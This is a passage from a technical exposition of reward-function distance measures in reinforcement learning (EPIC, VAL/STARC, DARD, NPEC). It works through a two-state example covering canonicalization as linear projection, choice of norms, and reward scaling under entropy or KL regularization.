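An earlier example raised R1's reward for the impossible transition (x, stay, y) from 1 to 9. This doesn't change V^π, and the average in the fourth step gives the transition zero weight. The original and modified rewards therefore have the same canonical form, so the VAL distance between them is 0.

EPIC's averages include the 9. With uniform D_S and D_A, its canonical forms on all eight combinations of state, action and next state are

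| Transition | R1 | R1 with the 9 |
|---|---|---|
| (x, stay, x) | −0.5 | −2 |
| (x, stay, y) | 0.5 | 6 |
| (x, switch, x) | −0.5 | −2 |
| (x, switch, y) | 0.5 | −2 |
| any move from y to x | −0.5 | 0 |
| any move from y to y | 0.5 | 0 |

With uniform coverage of all eight transitions, the correlation is 0.41 and the EPIC distance is about 0.54. The earlier distance of 0.71 for the same pair came from a coverage distribution limited to the four possible moves. Excluding impossible transitions from the comparison made the result worse because the 9 had already entered the averages. VAL avoids this problem under any coverage distribution because its form on (x, stay, y) is the advantage of staying in x.

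The protection depends on computing V^π under the real dynamics. Skalse and colleagues remark that their proof holds whichever environment supplies V^π, so one could pick an environment and a policy that make the computation easy. This is true for shaping, which lowers value functions by Φ under any dynamics, but not for redistribution. Suppose V^π comes from EPIC's imaginary environment and only the final average uses the real dynamics. On the four possible moves, R1's canonical form is then (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), while that of the version with the 9 is (−2, −2, 0, 0), although the two rewards differ only by redistribution. Averaging the reward over real next states before computing V^π in another environment removes the redistribution but can leave shaping behind, because a shaping term averaged under one set of dynamics is generally no longer a shaping term under another.

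### Leaving out the average (VALPotential)

VALPotential uses only the first three steps, which give R(s,a,s') + γV^π(s') − V^π(s), where V^π is computed in the real environment. It removes shaping but not redistribution, so it does not meet the STARC definition.

VALPotential keeps some differences between rewards that VAL removes, as in the slippery version of the example, where switching from x succeeds with probability 0.8. R1 gives 1 for a successful switch and 0 for a failed one, while the alternative reward from the first section gives 0 and 4. With a uniform π, VALPotential gives these moves 0.63 and −0.42 under R1, and −0.37 and 3.58 under the alternative. Weighted by the probabilities of success and failure, both pairs average 0.42, which VAL assigns to both moves. If D weights the four state-action pairs equally and draws next states from the dynamics, the distance between the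 two rewards is 0.66 under VALPotential and 0 under VAL.

When every action has only one possible outcome, VAL and VALPotential differ only on impossible transitions, so a comparison that ignores those transitions can use either. When outcomes are random, the difference may still be small if the comparison gives unlikely transitions little weight. Skalse and colleagues measured how well various distances tracked regret over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. With the L2 norm, the correlation was 0.856 for VAL and 0.782 for VALPotential. Weighting each transition by its probability raised the correlation for VALPotential to 0.845. It did not change the correlation for VAL, because VAL's canonical form does not depend on the next state.

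### Computing VAL from samples

An obvious worry about VAL is that it depends on the transition function, which users seldom know. Skalse and colleagues reply that VAL only requires samples from it, and anyone who can train an agent in an environment can sample from that environment. In a small process, one can compute the value function exactly. In a large or continuous one, they suggest the following procedure:

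- choose a policy that is easy to evaluate, such as one that acts at random,
- train a neural network to predict its returns, without ever changing the policy,
- for each state and action in the comparison, sample next states and average R(s,a,S') + γV^π(S') − V^π(s) over them,
- estimate the size of each canonical form, and the distance between the two, from a sample of transitions.

The third step needs several next states for the same state and action. With only one, it returns the VALPotential value of that transition and does not remove redistribution. A simulator that can be reset to any state can supply as many next states as needed, but recorded data from a continuous environment rarely contain two for the same state and action.

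Users can also replace the last step with EPIC's Pearson distance, which matches the L2 formula if they first subtract each canonical form's average over D. The rule is still a canonicalization after this subtraction.

Errors in the estimated value function can give equivalent rewards different canonical forms. If the network's estimate is too high by e(s) in state s, the canonical form changes by γ times the average of e(S'), minus e(s). This change is a shaping term with potential e, so the estimated form still ranks all policies correctly. But networks trained on two equivalent rewards make different errors, so the estimated forms differ. In the two-state process, suppose that the estimate of V^π(y) under R2 is −2 instead of −3, and that all other values are exact. The distance between R1 and R2 is then 0.31 instead of 0.

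### The Reacher test

Skalse and colleagues tried this procedure in Reacher, the simulated robotic arm that also served to test DARD. The state has 11 continuous dimensions and the action two, the dynamics are deterministic, and the discount factor was 0.99. The reference reward, GroundTruth, is the negative of the distance between fingertip and target, minus a penalty for large actions. The authors compared it with four others:

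- PotentialShaped adds shaping with a random linear function of the state as the potential,
- SecondPeak also takes into account the distance to a second target, with a weight of 0.2,
- Random is a random linear function of the state, action and next state,
- Negative is GroundTruth with its sign reversed.

The fixed policy chose actions uniformly at random, and a four-layer network estimated its value function. Rewards were compared on states and actions drawn uniformly, with next states taken from the simulator. The L2 distance was not halved, so it runs from 0 to 2, and unrelated rewards are about 1.41 apart. The last column of the table converts each estimated distance d into the correlation it implies, 1 − d²/2.

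| Reward | Exact distance | Estimated distance | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PotentialShaped | 0 | 0.8968 | 0.60 |
| SecondPeak | not known | 1.2570 | 0.21 |
| Random | about 1.41 expected | 1.3778 | 0.05 |
| Negative | 2 | 1.706 | −0.46 |

The estimates are in the expected order, but a true distance of 0 was estimated as 0.8968. Skalse and colleagues think this is probably because the estimate sums absolute values, so errors in either direction increase it. That explains the first row but not the last, where the estimate is too low. Independent errors in the two canonical forms would explain both, because they weaken any correlation, positive or negative, and so pull all distances towards 1.41.

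The value networks are the most plausible source of these errors. Reacher is deterministic, so one next state per action is enough, and exact value functions would have given GroundTruth and PotentialShaped the same canonical form on every sampled transition, however small the sample. The network for PotentialShaped had to learn the random potential as well as the returns. It was also probably trained on states that a random policy visits, while the comparison used states drawn uniformly. When a single action changes little, its advantage is often a small difference between two large values, so a modest error in the values can be large compared with the advantage.

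The STARC paper does not treat the inflated distances as a fundamental problem for ranking rewards, but the gaps between the estimates are small. SecondPeak mostly agrees with the reference reward, yet its estimate is closer to that of Random than to that of PotentialShaped, and the table gives no margins of error. Someone who measured a distance of 0.9 for a learned reward could not tell whether it was equivalent to the true one. Including a shaped copy of the reference reward in every comparison, as was done here, at least shows what estimate a true distance of 0 produces with the same networks and samples.

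An appendix to the paper describes another reward, SPrime, that equals GroundTruth on possible transitions and is random on all others. SPrime would have tested VAL's main advantage over EPIC, but the results table doesn't include it.

### When the dynamics change

Sampling handles unknown dynamics only if the user can sample from the environment. When a reward is learned in one environment and will be used in another, Skalse and colleagues recommend computing the distance with the dynamics of the new environment. They conclude that depending on the dynamics is not a meaningful limitation, and note that anyone who disagrees can use a distance that ignores the dynamics, as EPIC does, with weaker guarantees.

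This reply is convincing when the new environment is available for testing. Otherwise, a VAL distance of 0 can be falsely reassuring. If "stay" in x begins to take the agent to y one time in five, as in the earlier example, the VAL distance between R1 and the version with the 9 rises from 0 to 0.78. Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the dynamics, however small, can cause this kind of problem. For any two different transition functions, we can find two rewards that are equivalent under the first but whose distance under the second is as close to the maximum as we like.

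## Canonicalization as a linear projection

EPIC and VAL use different formulas, but both are linear and both pick one member from each class of equivalent rewards. Treating rewards as vectors lets us describe every such choice in the same way and ask whether one member of a class represents it more naturally than the others. As before, we calculated the numbers for the two-state process by hand from the formulas.

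### Counting dimensions

A reward function assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state, so it is a point in a space with |S||A||S| dimensions. For the two-state process, this space has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 dimensions. Sums and multiples of shaping terms are also shaping terms, so the shaping terms form a subspace. When γ is below 1, this subspace has |S| dimensions, one for each value of the potential. Different potentials give different shaping terms, because the shaping term on a transition from s back to s is (γ − 1)Φ(s), which determines Φ(s).

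S'-redistribution adds a reward whose average over next states is zero for every state and action. These |S||A| conditions leave a subspace of |S||A|(|S| − 1) dimensions. A shaping term belongs to this subspace only if, for every state and action, Φ(s) equals γ times the average of Φ over the next states. This is impossible at the state where Φ is largest in absolute value, unless Φ is zero everywhere. The two subspaces therefore share only the zero reward, so shaping removes another |S| dimensions. Subtracting both from |S||A||S| leaves |S|(|A| − 1), the number of dimensions that affect the policy order according to Skalse and colleagues.

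In their random environments, which have 32 states and 4 actions, a reward has 4,096 dimensions. Redistribution accounts for 3,968 of them and shaping for 32, so only 96 matter. In the two-state process, redistribution accounts for 4 dimensions and shaping for 2, so only 2 matter.

A linear projection can remove shaping and redistribution because they add members of a fixed subspace, but it can't remove positive scaling, which moves each reward along its own line through zero.

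### Choosing a complement

Let N be the subspace of harmless additions, which contains only the shaping terms for EPIC and both shaping and redistribution for VAL. Ignoring scale, two rewards are equivalent if their difference lies in N, so the equivalence classes are parallel copies of N. If the space of rewards is drawn as a plane with N as the vertical line through zero, the classes are all the vertical lines. A linear canonicalization then corresponds to choosing a non-vertical line through zero and moving each reward vertically onto it.

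Such a rule is always a projection, meaning that applying it a second time changes nothing. The canonical form c(R) differs from R by a member of N, and c sends every member of N to zero, so c(c(R)) = c(R). Conversely, a complement of N is a subspace that shares only zero with N and, together with N, spans the whole space. Every class meets a given complement in exactly one point, which can serve as the canonical form. Choosing a linear canonicalization therefore means choosing a complement of N.

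If the extra line in the drawing is horizontal, each reward moves at a right angle to that line, and the projection is orthogonal. If the line is tilted, the projection is oblique.

### EPIC, VAL and DARD

EPIC's complement consists of the rewards whose average in every state is zero when actions are drawn from D_A and next states from D_S. VAL's complement consists of the rewards that don't depend on the next state and whose average over the actions of the fixed policy π is zero in every state. Either projection is orthogonal only if every reward in its complement is perpendicular to every shaping term, meaning that the products of their corresponding entries add up to zero.

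In the two-state process, shaping with a potential of 1 in x and 0 in y adds (−0.5, −1, 0.5, 0) to the rewards for the moves xx, xy, yx and yy. EPIC's canonical form of R1 is (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). The dot product of these two vectors is 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.25 + 0 = −0.5. It would be zero if the projection were orthogonal, so EPIC's projection is oblique. VAL with a uniform policy gives R1 the same form on these moves, so its projection is also oblique.

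Other choices of D_S, D_A or π would not make the canonicalized rewards perpendicular to shaping. A potential at s changes the rewards for moves both into and out of s, so a reward perpendicular to shaping must satisfy a condition that involves both. The averages that EPIC and VAL set to zero include only moves out of a state.

DARD is linear and sends shaping terms to zero, but it is not a projection in general, because R and its canonical form can differ by more than shaping, as the altered version of R1 showed. In the two-state process, this happens only when the reward for the same move depends on the action taken. For rewards that depend only on where a move starts and ends, DARD with uniform actions coincides with EPIC under uniform distributions, so it acts as a projection.

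### The shortest member of a class

An orthogonal projection maps each reward to the shortest member of its class. Skalse and colleagues call a canonicalization minimal for a norm, which is a measure of size, if c(R) is no larger than any reward that differs from R by shaping and S'-redistribution. They prove that each weighted L2 norm has exactly one minimal canonicalization. A weighted L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, each multiplied by a positive weight.

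R can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a part in N and a part perpendicular to N, and the proof takes the perpendicular part as c(R). Every member of the class is c(R) + n for some n in N. Since c(R) and n are perpendicular, the squared length of their sum is |c(R)|² + |n|² by Pythagoras' theorem, which is smallest when n is zero. The split is linear in R, so c is linear.

If the goal is to remove only shaping, we can write the condition for the shortest member explicitly. It must be perpendicular to the shaping term whose potential is 1 in a single state s and 0 elsewhere. This term is −1 on moves from s to other states, γ on moves into s from other states, and γ − 1 on moves from s to itself. With equal weights, the products add up to γ times the total reward into s, minus the total reward out of s. Each state has as many incoming as outgoing transitions when all combinations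 count, so the condition is that

average reward out of s = γ × average reward into s, for every state s.

For R1, shaping with unknown potentials Φ(x) and Φ(y) turns this condition into two equations:

- 1.5Φ(x) − Φ(y) = 1,
- 1.5Φ(y) − Φ(x) = 0.

The solution is Φ(x) = 1.2 and Φ(y) = 0.8, and the shaped reward is (−0.6, 0.2, −0.2, 0.6). As a check, the rewards out of x average −0.2 and those into x average −0.4, which is twice as much, as it should be at γ = 0.5. Starting from R2 gives Φ(x) = 1.2 and Φ(y) = −3.2, and the same canonical form. The table compares it with other members of the class:

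| Reward | xx | xy | yx | yy | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | 0 | 3 | −4 | −1 | 26 |
| Form built by hand | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 8 |
| R1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| VAL, π best | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| EPIC, and VAL with π uniform | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shortest | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

An orthogonal projection never moves two rewards further apart. Jenner and colleagues prove this for their canonicalization, the shaping-only version of the minimal one. An oblique projection can enlarge the difference between two rewards. In this example, EPIC enlarges differences by at most 12%, but the hand-built rule can more than triple them. Small errors in a learned reward could grow by as much. Minimal forms also give tighter regret bounds, which a later section covers.

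The minimal form averages zero, because adding a constant is a kind of shaping and the form is perpendicular to all shaping. The Pearson distance and the L2 formula therefore agree, as long as the comparison uses the same weights as the norm. EPIC needs a separate condition on its distributions for the two to agree.

When redistribution is included, the weights also determine how the minimal form's values vary across next states. Under the plain L2 norm, the values are proportional to the next states' probabilities, so impossible transitions get 0. If each transition's weight includes its probability as a factor, all possible next states of a state-action pair get the same value, as under VAL.

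### Why other norms can fail

The existence proof relies on right angles, which other norms lack. Skalse and colleagues do not settle what happens for those norms, but the two-state process shows two ways they can fail.

Several members can tie for the smallest L1 norm, the sum of absolute values. For example, a reward of 1 for staying and −1 for switching, or (1, −1, −1, 1) in the usual order, has an L1 norm of 4, and no equivalent reward has a smaller one. But shaping it with a potential of 1 in x gives (0.5, −2, −0.5, 1), which also has an L1 norm of 4.

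Under the L∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value, each class has a single smallest choice of values for the four possible moves, but the rule that picks it is not linear. The rule sends the reward R3, which is 1 on xy only, to (−1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0), and its mirror image, which is 1 on yx only, to (0, 1/3, 1/3, −1/3). A linear rule would have to send the sum of the two rewards to (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3, −1/3), but the smallest member of that sum's class is (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5). STARC requires canonicalizations to be linear, so this process has no minimal canonicalization for the L∞ norm.

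### Shaping as a gradient

Jenner and colleagues use vector calculus to derive the same shaping-only representative. They draw states as points and allowed transitions as arrows, with one arrow for each action that can cause the transition. On an ordinary graph, the gradient of a function Φ assigns to each arrow the difference Φ(s') − Φ(s). With a discount factor, the gradient becomes γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which is the shaping term. The return of a path corresponds to a line integral, and the telescoping sum from the first section corresponds to the theorem that the line integral of a gradient depends only on the path's endpoints.

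In calculus, a vector field is conservative if its integral between two points doesn't depend on the path. Similarly, a reward is conservative if all infinite paths from the same state have the same return. Jenner and colleagues prove that the conservative rewards are exactly the shaping terms with bounded potentials. The potential Φ(s) is minus the common return from s.

This result strengthens the converse that Ng, Harada and Russell proved, which assumed that any transition might be possible. A designer often knows that some transitions are impossible. For example, they may know that an agent cannot jump across a grid, even if they don't know where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues show that this knowledge permits no further additive changes if the graph has distinguishing actions, meaning that whenever a state can lead to two different next states, different actions could lead to them.

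Every policy is optimal under the zero reward. If adding F to a reward never changes which policies are optimal, then all policies must be equally good under F alone. For any two paths from the same state, there are allowed dynamics in which the agent can choose either one, so F must give both the same return. F is therefore conservative, which makes it a shaping term. Knowing which transitions are impossible thus gives a designer no new way to change the rewards on the others, whereas S'-redistribution requires knowing the actual transition probabilities.

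The same framework has a counterpart of the curl, which measures how far a field is from being a gradient. It compares the returns of two-step paths that have the same start and end but may pass through different states. For a shaping term, these returns are always equal. Conversely, a reward for which they are always equal is a shaping term if any two moves out of a state can be followed by moves that meet in a common state, as in the two-state process.

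We can therefore use the curl to identify equivalent rewards without a canonical form. Under R1, going from x back to x in two steps earns 0 via x and 1 via y. Under R2, it earns 0 via x and 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 via y. Under both rewards, going via y also earns 1 more than going via x for the other three combinations of start and end states. Under R3, the difference is 1, 0.5, 0 or −0.5, depending on the start and end states, so R3 is not a shaped version of R1.

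For a canonical form, Jenner and colleagues turn to divergence, which in physics measures the net flow out of a point. They define it through its relation to the gradient and derive the formula

div R(s) = (1/ν(s)) × [sum of wR over moves out of s − γ × sum of wR over moves into s],

where w is a positive weight for each transition and ν a positive weight for each state. The expression in brackets is the weighted version of the condition for the shortest member, so a reward with zero divergence everywhere is perpendicular to all shaping. Each shaping class contains exactly one such reward, and that is the canonical form. The weights ν have no influence on it, because they only multiply the divergence, which is zero.

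Their rule avoids EPIC's sensitivity to the rewards of impossible transitions because it uses only transitions in the graph. The earlier example raised R1's reward for the impossible transition (x, stay, y) from 1 to 9. If the graph leaves that transition out, the canonical form doesn't change. If the graph includes all eight transitions with equal weights, the orthogonal projection is about as sensitive as EPIC. The change then adds −1.6, −2.8, 0.8 and −0.4 to the canonical rewards of the four possible moves, compared with −1.5, −2.5, 0.5 and −0.5 under EPIC.

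### What the shortest form costs

For a small process, canonicalization adds little computation. EPIC computes its averages in one pass through all the reward values. VAL needs the value function of π, which is found by solving a linear system with one equation per state. The minimal form also requires solving a linear system with one equation per state, where the unknowns are the values of the potential. Its solution is unique if γ is below 1 and every state lies on some loop. Neither system's coefficients depend on the reward, so a user comparing many rewards can do most of the computation once.

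Skalse and colleagues nevertheless left the fully minimal canonicalizations out of their experiment because they considered them "prohibitively expensive to compute". They tested only a version that removes shaping, and omitted the L∞ norm for its normalization step because the optimization did not converge. Their objection to the full version seems too strong for the L2 norm, since one can average over next states and then solve a weighted least-squares problem with one unknown per state. In their environments, both versions involve 32 unknowns, but the full version would have 128 terms, compared with 4,096 for the shaping-only version.

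The shaping-only version tracked regret no better than EPIC. With L2 for both normalization and distance, both had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, and with L1 the correlations were 0.815 and 0.814. This is probably because shaping accounts for only 32 of the 4,096 dimensions in these environments, so the two forms are almost the same for random rewards. VAL's much larger advantage probably comes from removing redistribution.

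In large or continuous environments, nobody can solve for every state separately, so a neural network has to represent the potential. Training adjusts it to minimize the average of

(R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s))²

over sampled transitions. The expression in brackets is familiar in reinforcement learning as the temporal-difference error, the mismatch between the value that Φ assigns to s and what the next step suggests. VAL uses the potential for which this error averages zero in each state under π, and the minimal form uses the potential that makes its square as small as possible overall. For R1, VAL's potential with a uniform policy is 1 in both states, compared with 1.2 and 0.8 here.

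Removing only shaping requires one next state per recorded step. Removing redistribution as well involves squaring an average over next states, and an unbiased estimate of that square requires at least two independent next states for the same state and action. VAL's final averaging step is similarly difficult to compute from recorded data.

An imperfect potential still gives a reward in the right equivalence class. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of this approximate form exceeds the smallest possible value by exactly the squared length of the leftover shaping. If the lengths are measured accurately, the shorter of two attempts to canonicalize the same reward is therefore closer to the correct form, a simple check that VAL lacks.

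This kind of search has performed poorly, however. In NPEC, the alternative to EPIC that Gleave and colleagues tested, the denominator is the distance from a reward to the nearest pure shaping term, which is the length of the reward's shaping-only minimal form. With the L2 norm, NPEC depends only on the correlation ρ between the two rewards' minimal forms. It equals √(1 − ρ²) when ρ is positive and 1 otherwise. For R1 and R3 with equal weights, ρ is 0.41 and NPEC is 0.91. Because NPEC is 1 whenever ρ is zero or negative, it does not distinguish unrelated rewards from opposite ones, unlike the Pearson distance between the same forms.

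On PointMass, NPEC's search for a potential stopped before finding the minimum. EPIC computes averages and needs no search, which is its main practical advantage over the minimal form.

### The weights bring the distributions back

Which reward in a class is shortest depends on the weights used to measure length, so picking the shortest still requires choosing weights. Jenner and colleagues keep the weights in their formulas for this reason. Leaving them out would mean choosing equal weights, and in a continuous space, what counts as equal depends on the coordinates. For example, a distribution that is uniform over a robot's speed is not uniform over its kinetic energy.

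The comparison of R1 and R3 shows how much the weights matter. As in the earlier test of EPIC, let p be the probability of y, and let each move's weight be the product of the probabilities of its start and end. With p = 0.9, the shortest equivalent of R1 is no longer (−0.6, 0.2, −0.2, 0.6) but (−1.08, −0.28, −0.68, 0.12). The distances between R1 and R3, using the same weights for the comparison, are

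| Probability of y | EPIC | Minimal form |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The minimal form is almost as sensitive to the choice of distribution as EPIC is. It involves fewer choices, though, because one set of weights determines both the canonical form and the comparison, while EPIC lets the user choose D_S, D_A and D separately. It also requires every weight to be positive, so a user who wants to ignore a transition has to remove it from the graph, which makes the decision explicit.

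## Choosing the scale of the canonical reward

After canonicalization, the normalization step removes the scale of a reward by dividing its canonical form by one of several measures of that form's size. As before, the figures for the two-state process come from applying the formulas by hand.

### Why scale comes last

Shaping can change the size of a reward by any amount, so a size measured before canonicalization may reflect mostly shaping. The L2 norm is √2 for R1 and √26 for its shaped version R2. If we divided by these norms first and then applied VAL with a uniform policy, the canonical forms would have norms of 0.71 and 0.20, and the distance between these equivalent rewards would be 0.51 instead of 0. Canonicalizing first gives both rewards the same form, and so the same size under any measure.

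Scale also needs a different kind of rule. The minimal canonicalization picks the shortest of the rewards that differ by shaping and redistribution. Positive scaling leaves no shortest reward to pick, because half of any nonzero reward is shorter and ranks policies the same way. Every class therefore comes arbitrarily close to the zero reward, but only the class of rewards that make all policies equally good contains it. This is why NPEC could not minimize over both classes at once. Normalization avoids the problem by setting the size to 1 instead of minimizing it.

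### The common norms

The table compares the sizes of two VAL forms, again with a uniform policy. On the moves xx, xy, yx and yy, the VAL form of R1 is (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). The VAL form of R3, which rewards only the move from x to y, is (−0.375, 0.375, 0.125, −0.125).

| Measure of size | R1 | R3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm (sum of absolute values) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| L2 norm | 1 | 0.56 | 1.79 |
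| L∞ norm (largest absolute value) | 0.5 | 0.375 | 1.33 |
| Range of returns, either start equally likely | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The ratio determines where two normalized rewards appear to differ. If we divide by the L∞ norm, R1 and R3 differ only on moves out of y. If we divide by the L2 norm, they also differ on moves out of x, where R1 is ±0.5 and R3 is ±0.67.

In an appendix, Gleave and colleagues define a family of distances. Each one normalizes two canonical forms and takes half the distance between them, using the same norm for both steps. The result is never above 1, because two forms of size 1 are at most 2 apart. The distance between R1 and R3 is 0.50 with L1, 0.53 with L2 and 0.67 with L∞. The limit doesn't hold if the two steps use different norms. Normalizing with L∞ and comparing with L2 would put R1 and its negative at distance 2.

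The norms also differ in how they respond to outliers. Suppose a canonical form has values of 1 or −1 on a thousand transitions and 100 on one more. The outlier raises the average absolute value from 1 to about 1.1, the root mean square from 1 to 3.3, and the maximum from 1 to 100. After L∞ normalization, the thousand ordinary values have magnitude 0.01, so a comparison would depend almost entirely on the outlier. If the value of 100 is a network's error, L1 is the safest of the three. If it represents a real catastrophe, a user may want it to dominate the comparison.

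A weighted norm gives some transitions more influence than others. EPIC weights transitions by the coverage distribution D. Skalse and colleagues also tried weighting them by their probability under the environment's dynamics, but this weighting makes no difference for VAL with the L1 or L2 norm.

Weighting the size of an EPIC form by the dynamics can make the size zero even when the form is not. For example, a reward could be 1 on the impossible transition (x, stay, y), −1 on the impossible transition (x, switch, x) and 0 everywhere else. Under uniform distributions, the average reward over transitions out of each state is zero, so this reward is its own EPIC form. But both non-zero values have a weight of zero, so the size is zero and the form can't be divided by it.

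### The norm inside EPIC

EPIC has no separate normalization step because the Pearson correlation already divides by the standard deviation under D. To see how this relates to the L2 norm, let X and Y be the values of two canonical forms on a transition drawn from D. Subtract from each its average and divide by its standard deviation, and call the results Z_X and Z_Y. Each has an average square of 1, and the average of their product is the correlation ρ. Therefore

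E[(Z_X − Z_Y)²] = 1 + 1 − 2ρ = 4 × (1 − ρ)/2.

The last fraction is the square of the Pearson distance, so the Pearson distance is half the L2 distance between Z_X and Z_Y.

If both forms average zero over D, there is nothing to subtract, and the standard deviation equals the L2 norm weighted by D. Z_X and Z_Y are then simply the canonical forms divided by their norms, so

EPIC distance = ½ × L2 distance between C(R_A)/‖C(R_A)‖ and C(R_B)/‖C(R_B)‖.

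The averages are zero if D draws the state, action and next state independently from D_S, D_A and D_S. Skalse and colleagues write that the EPIC paper gives the formula without proof, but the proof above is in that paper's appendix. The proof by Skalse and colleagues is geometric. The correlation ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two forms, so by the law of cosines, the distance between them is √(2 − 2ρ) when both are scaled to length 1.

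When the averages are not zero, the L2 norm includes a constant that the standard deviation excludes. In the earlier example with averages from p = 0.5 and D from p = 0.9, the canonical form of R1 has an L2 norm of 0.5 but a standard deviation of 0.3. The constant is only shaping, so the standard deviation is the better measure here.

### The range of achievable returns

We can also measure a reward's size by the difference between the best and worst expected returns that policies can achieve, max J − min J. If we divide the reward by this range, the best policy's expected return is exactly 1 higher than the worst policy's, so a loss of 0.1 in expected return is a tenth of the gap between them.

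Skalse and colleagues prove that the range is a norm on the canonical forms of any STARC canonicalization. A norm must have four properties:

- It is never negative. The maximum is at least as large as the minimum.
- It scales with the reward. Multiplying R by c multiplies every J by c, and a negative c swaps the best and worst policies, so the range grows by a factor of |c|.
- The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes. The maximum of J₁ + J₂ is at most max J₁ + max J₂, and its minimum is at least min J₁ + min J₂.
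- Only the zero reward has size zero. If a canonical form has a range of zero, it makes all policies equally good, just as the zero reward does. The two must then differ only by shaping and redistribution, so they have the same canonical form, which is zero.

The last property does not hold for rewards in general. A reward of 1 for every move has a range of zero, as does every shaping term. The property also fails for EPIC forms, because EPIC does not remove redistribution. The reward on two impossible transitions from the previous example is its own EPIC form, but those transitions never occur under any policy, so its range is zero.

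Scale is normally measured after canonicalization, but the range can be measured before it. Shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and redistribution does not change returns, so a reward and its canonical form have the same range. For example, R1 and R2 both have a range of 2 before canonicalization. For the same reason, the range does not depend on the fixed policy in VAL, whereas the other norms do. The L2 norm of R1's canonical form is 1 with the uniform policy, 1.41 with the best policy and 2.83 with the policy that always stays.

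However, the range depends on where the agent starts. R1 has a range of 2 from either state. R3 has a range of 4/3 from x and 2/3 from y, because an agent in y needs an extra step before it can earn anything. Measured by range, R1 is therefore either 1.5 or 3 times as large as R3, although the starting state doesn't affect how either reward ranks policies.

A bad policy that nobody would use can also inflate the range. Suppose we change R1 so that moving from y to x gives a reward of −100. Starting in x, the best policy still earns 2 and never moving still earns 0, but moving back and forth forever now earns about −65. The difference between the best policy and never moving falls from the whole range to 3% of it.

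The main practical drawback of the range is the computation it takes. The other norms take one pass over the reward values, or a sample of them. The range requires an optimal policy for R and another for −R, since the worst policy under R is the best one under −R. In a small process, value iteration finds both. In a large one, each requires a training run, which reward distances are supposed to avoid. If a run stops short of the optimum, the estimated range is too small. Skalse and colleagues use the range in their proofs, but their experiments normalize only with plain and weighted L1, L2 and L∞ norms. A later section covers how much the choice among these affects the link between distance and regret.

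### Rewards close to zero

Normalization scales a canonical form of size 0.001 to size 1, just as it does one of size 1,000. This is correct if the values are exact, but it magnifies errors. Suppose the true reward is the same for every move, and two networks learn it with small, unrelated errors. The correct canonical form is zero, so each learned form consists only of errors. Normalization enlarges both to size 1, and the Pearson distance between the two nearly perfect copies is about 0.71, the value for unrelated rewards. DARD's large distances for smooth rewards had a similar cause, since the true canonical form was also small.

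The existing distances differ in how they treat the zero reward, which has no size to divide by:

- STARC leaves it at zero. If the comparison uses the same norm as the normalization, its distance from every other normalized form is 1, half of the maximum of 2.
- The Pearson distance is undefined, because a constant has no correlation with anything.
- NPEC sets the distance from any reward to the zero reward to 0, on the grounds that all policies are optimal under the zero reward. In the other direction, the distance from the zero reward to any reward not equivalent to it is 1.

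STARC's rule seems the most sensible of these. An agent with the zero reward has no reason to avoid the worst policy under the other reward, so the two rewards should not count as equivalent. But the rule applies only when the size is exactly zero. Rounding errors can give a constant reward a canonical form of size 10⁻¹⁶, which normalization would enlarge to 1. An implementation therefore needs a threshold below which it treats a form as zero. Reporting the size of each form before normalization, next to an estimate of its error, would help users see when a distance is mostly noise.

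### When the scale has to stay

Everything so far assumes that the agent maximizes only expected return. Many training methods add a bonus for the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its choices are. A temperature α sets the weight of this bonus relative to the reward. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that the optimal policy then depends on the scale of the reward, and that a poor choice of scale can drastically degrade performance.

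The reason is easiest to see for a single choice, such as a language model choosing a response y that earns a reward r(y). *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) derives the policy π that maximizes the average of r(y) − α log π(y). Apart from a constant, this average equals −α times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between π and a distribution proportional to exp(r(y)/α). The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the optimal policy chooses each response with probability proportional to exp(r(y)/α). Doubling r therefore has the same effect on this policy as halving α. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) uses this equivalence to leave the temperature α out of its formulas, by dividing the reward by α.

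In the two-state process, R1 gives a reward of 1 for arriving in y from either state, and the agent has the same options in both states. Going to y is therefore worth 1 more than going to x. With α = 1, the best policy goes to y with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73. Under 2R1 the probability is 0.88, although without the entropy bonus both rewards have the same optimal policy, which always goes to y. Normalization can change the policy too. An agent trained on the normalized VAL form of R1 at the same temperature goes to y with probability 0.73 with the L2 norm, 0.88 with L∞, and 0.62 with L1 or the range.

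Shaping and S'-redistribution are still harmless, because the entropy bonus does not depend on the reward. Users can therefore canonicalize as usual, but should divide by the temperature instead of a norm. Alternatively, the training method can adjust the temperature. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that learns the temperature α, so users do not have to tune it for each task. If such a method holds the entropy at a fixed level, doubling the reward doubles the temperature and leaves the policy unchanged.

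A KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference policy, has the same effect. *Ground States of Quantum Many Body Lattice Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that with a uniform reference, the divergence reduces to ordinary entropy. For any other reference π_ref, a penalty of weight β is the same as an entropy bonus of weight β plus a reward of β log π_ref. Substituting this into the formula above gives a best policy proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). If the reference policy goes to y with probability 0.1 from either state and β is 1, the best policy under R1 goes there with probability 0.23. Doubling R1 raises this to 0.45, and tripling it raises it to 0.69, which makes going to y the most likely action. A later section discusses whether each prompt should have its own scale when the policy is a language model.

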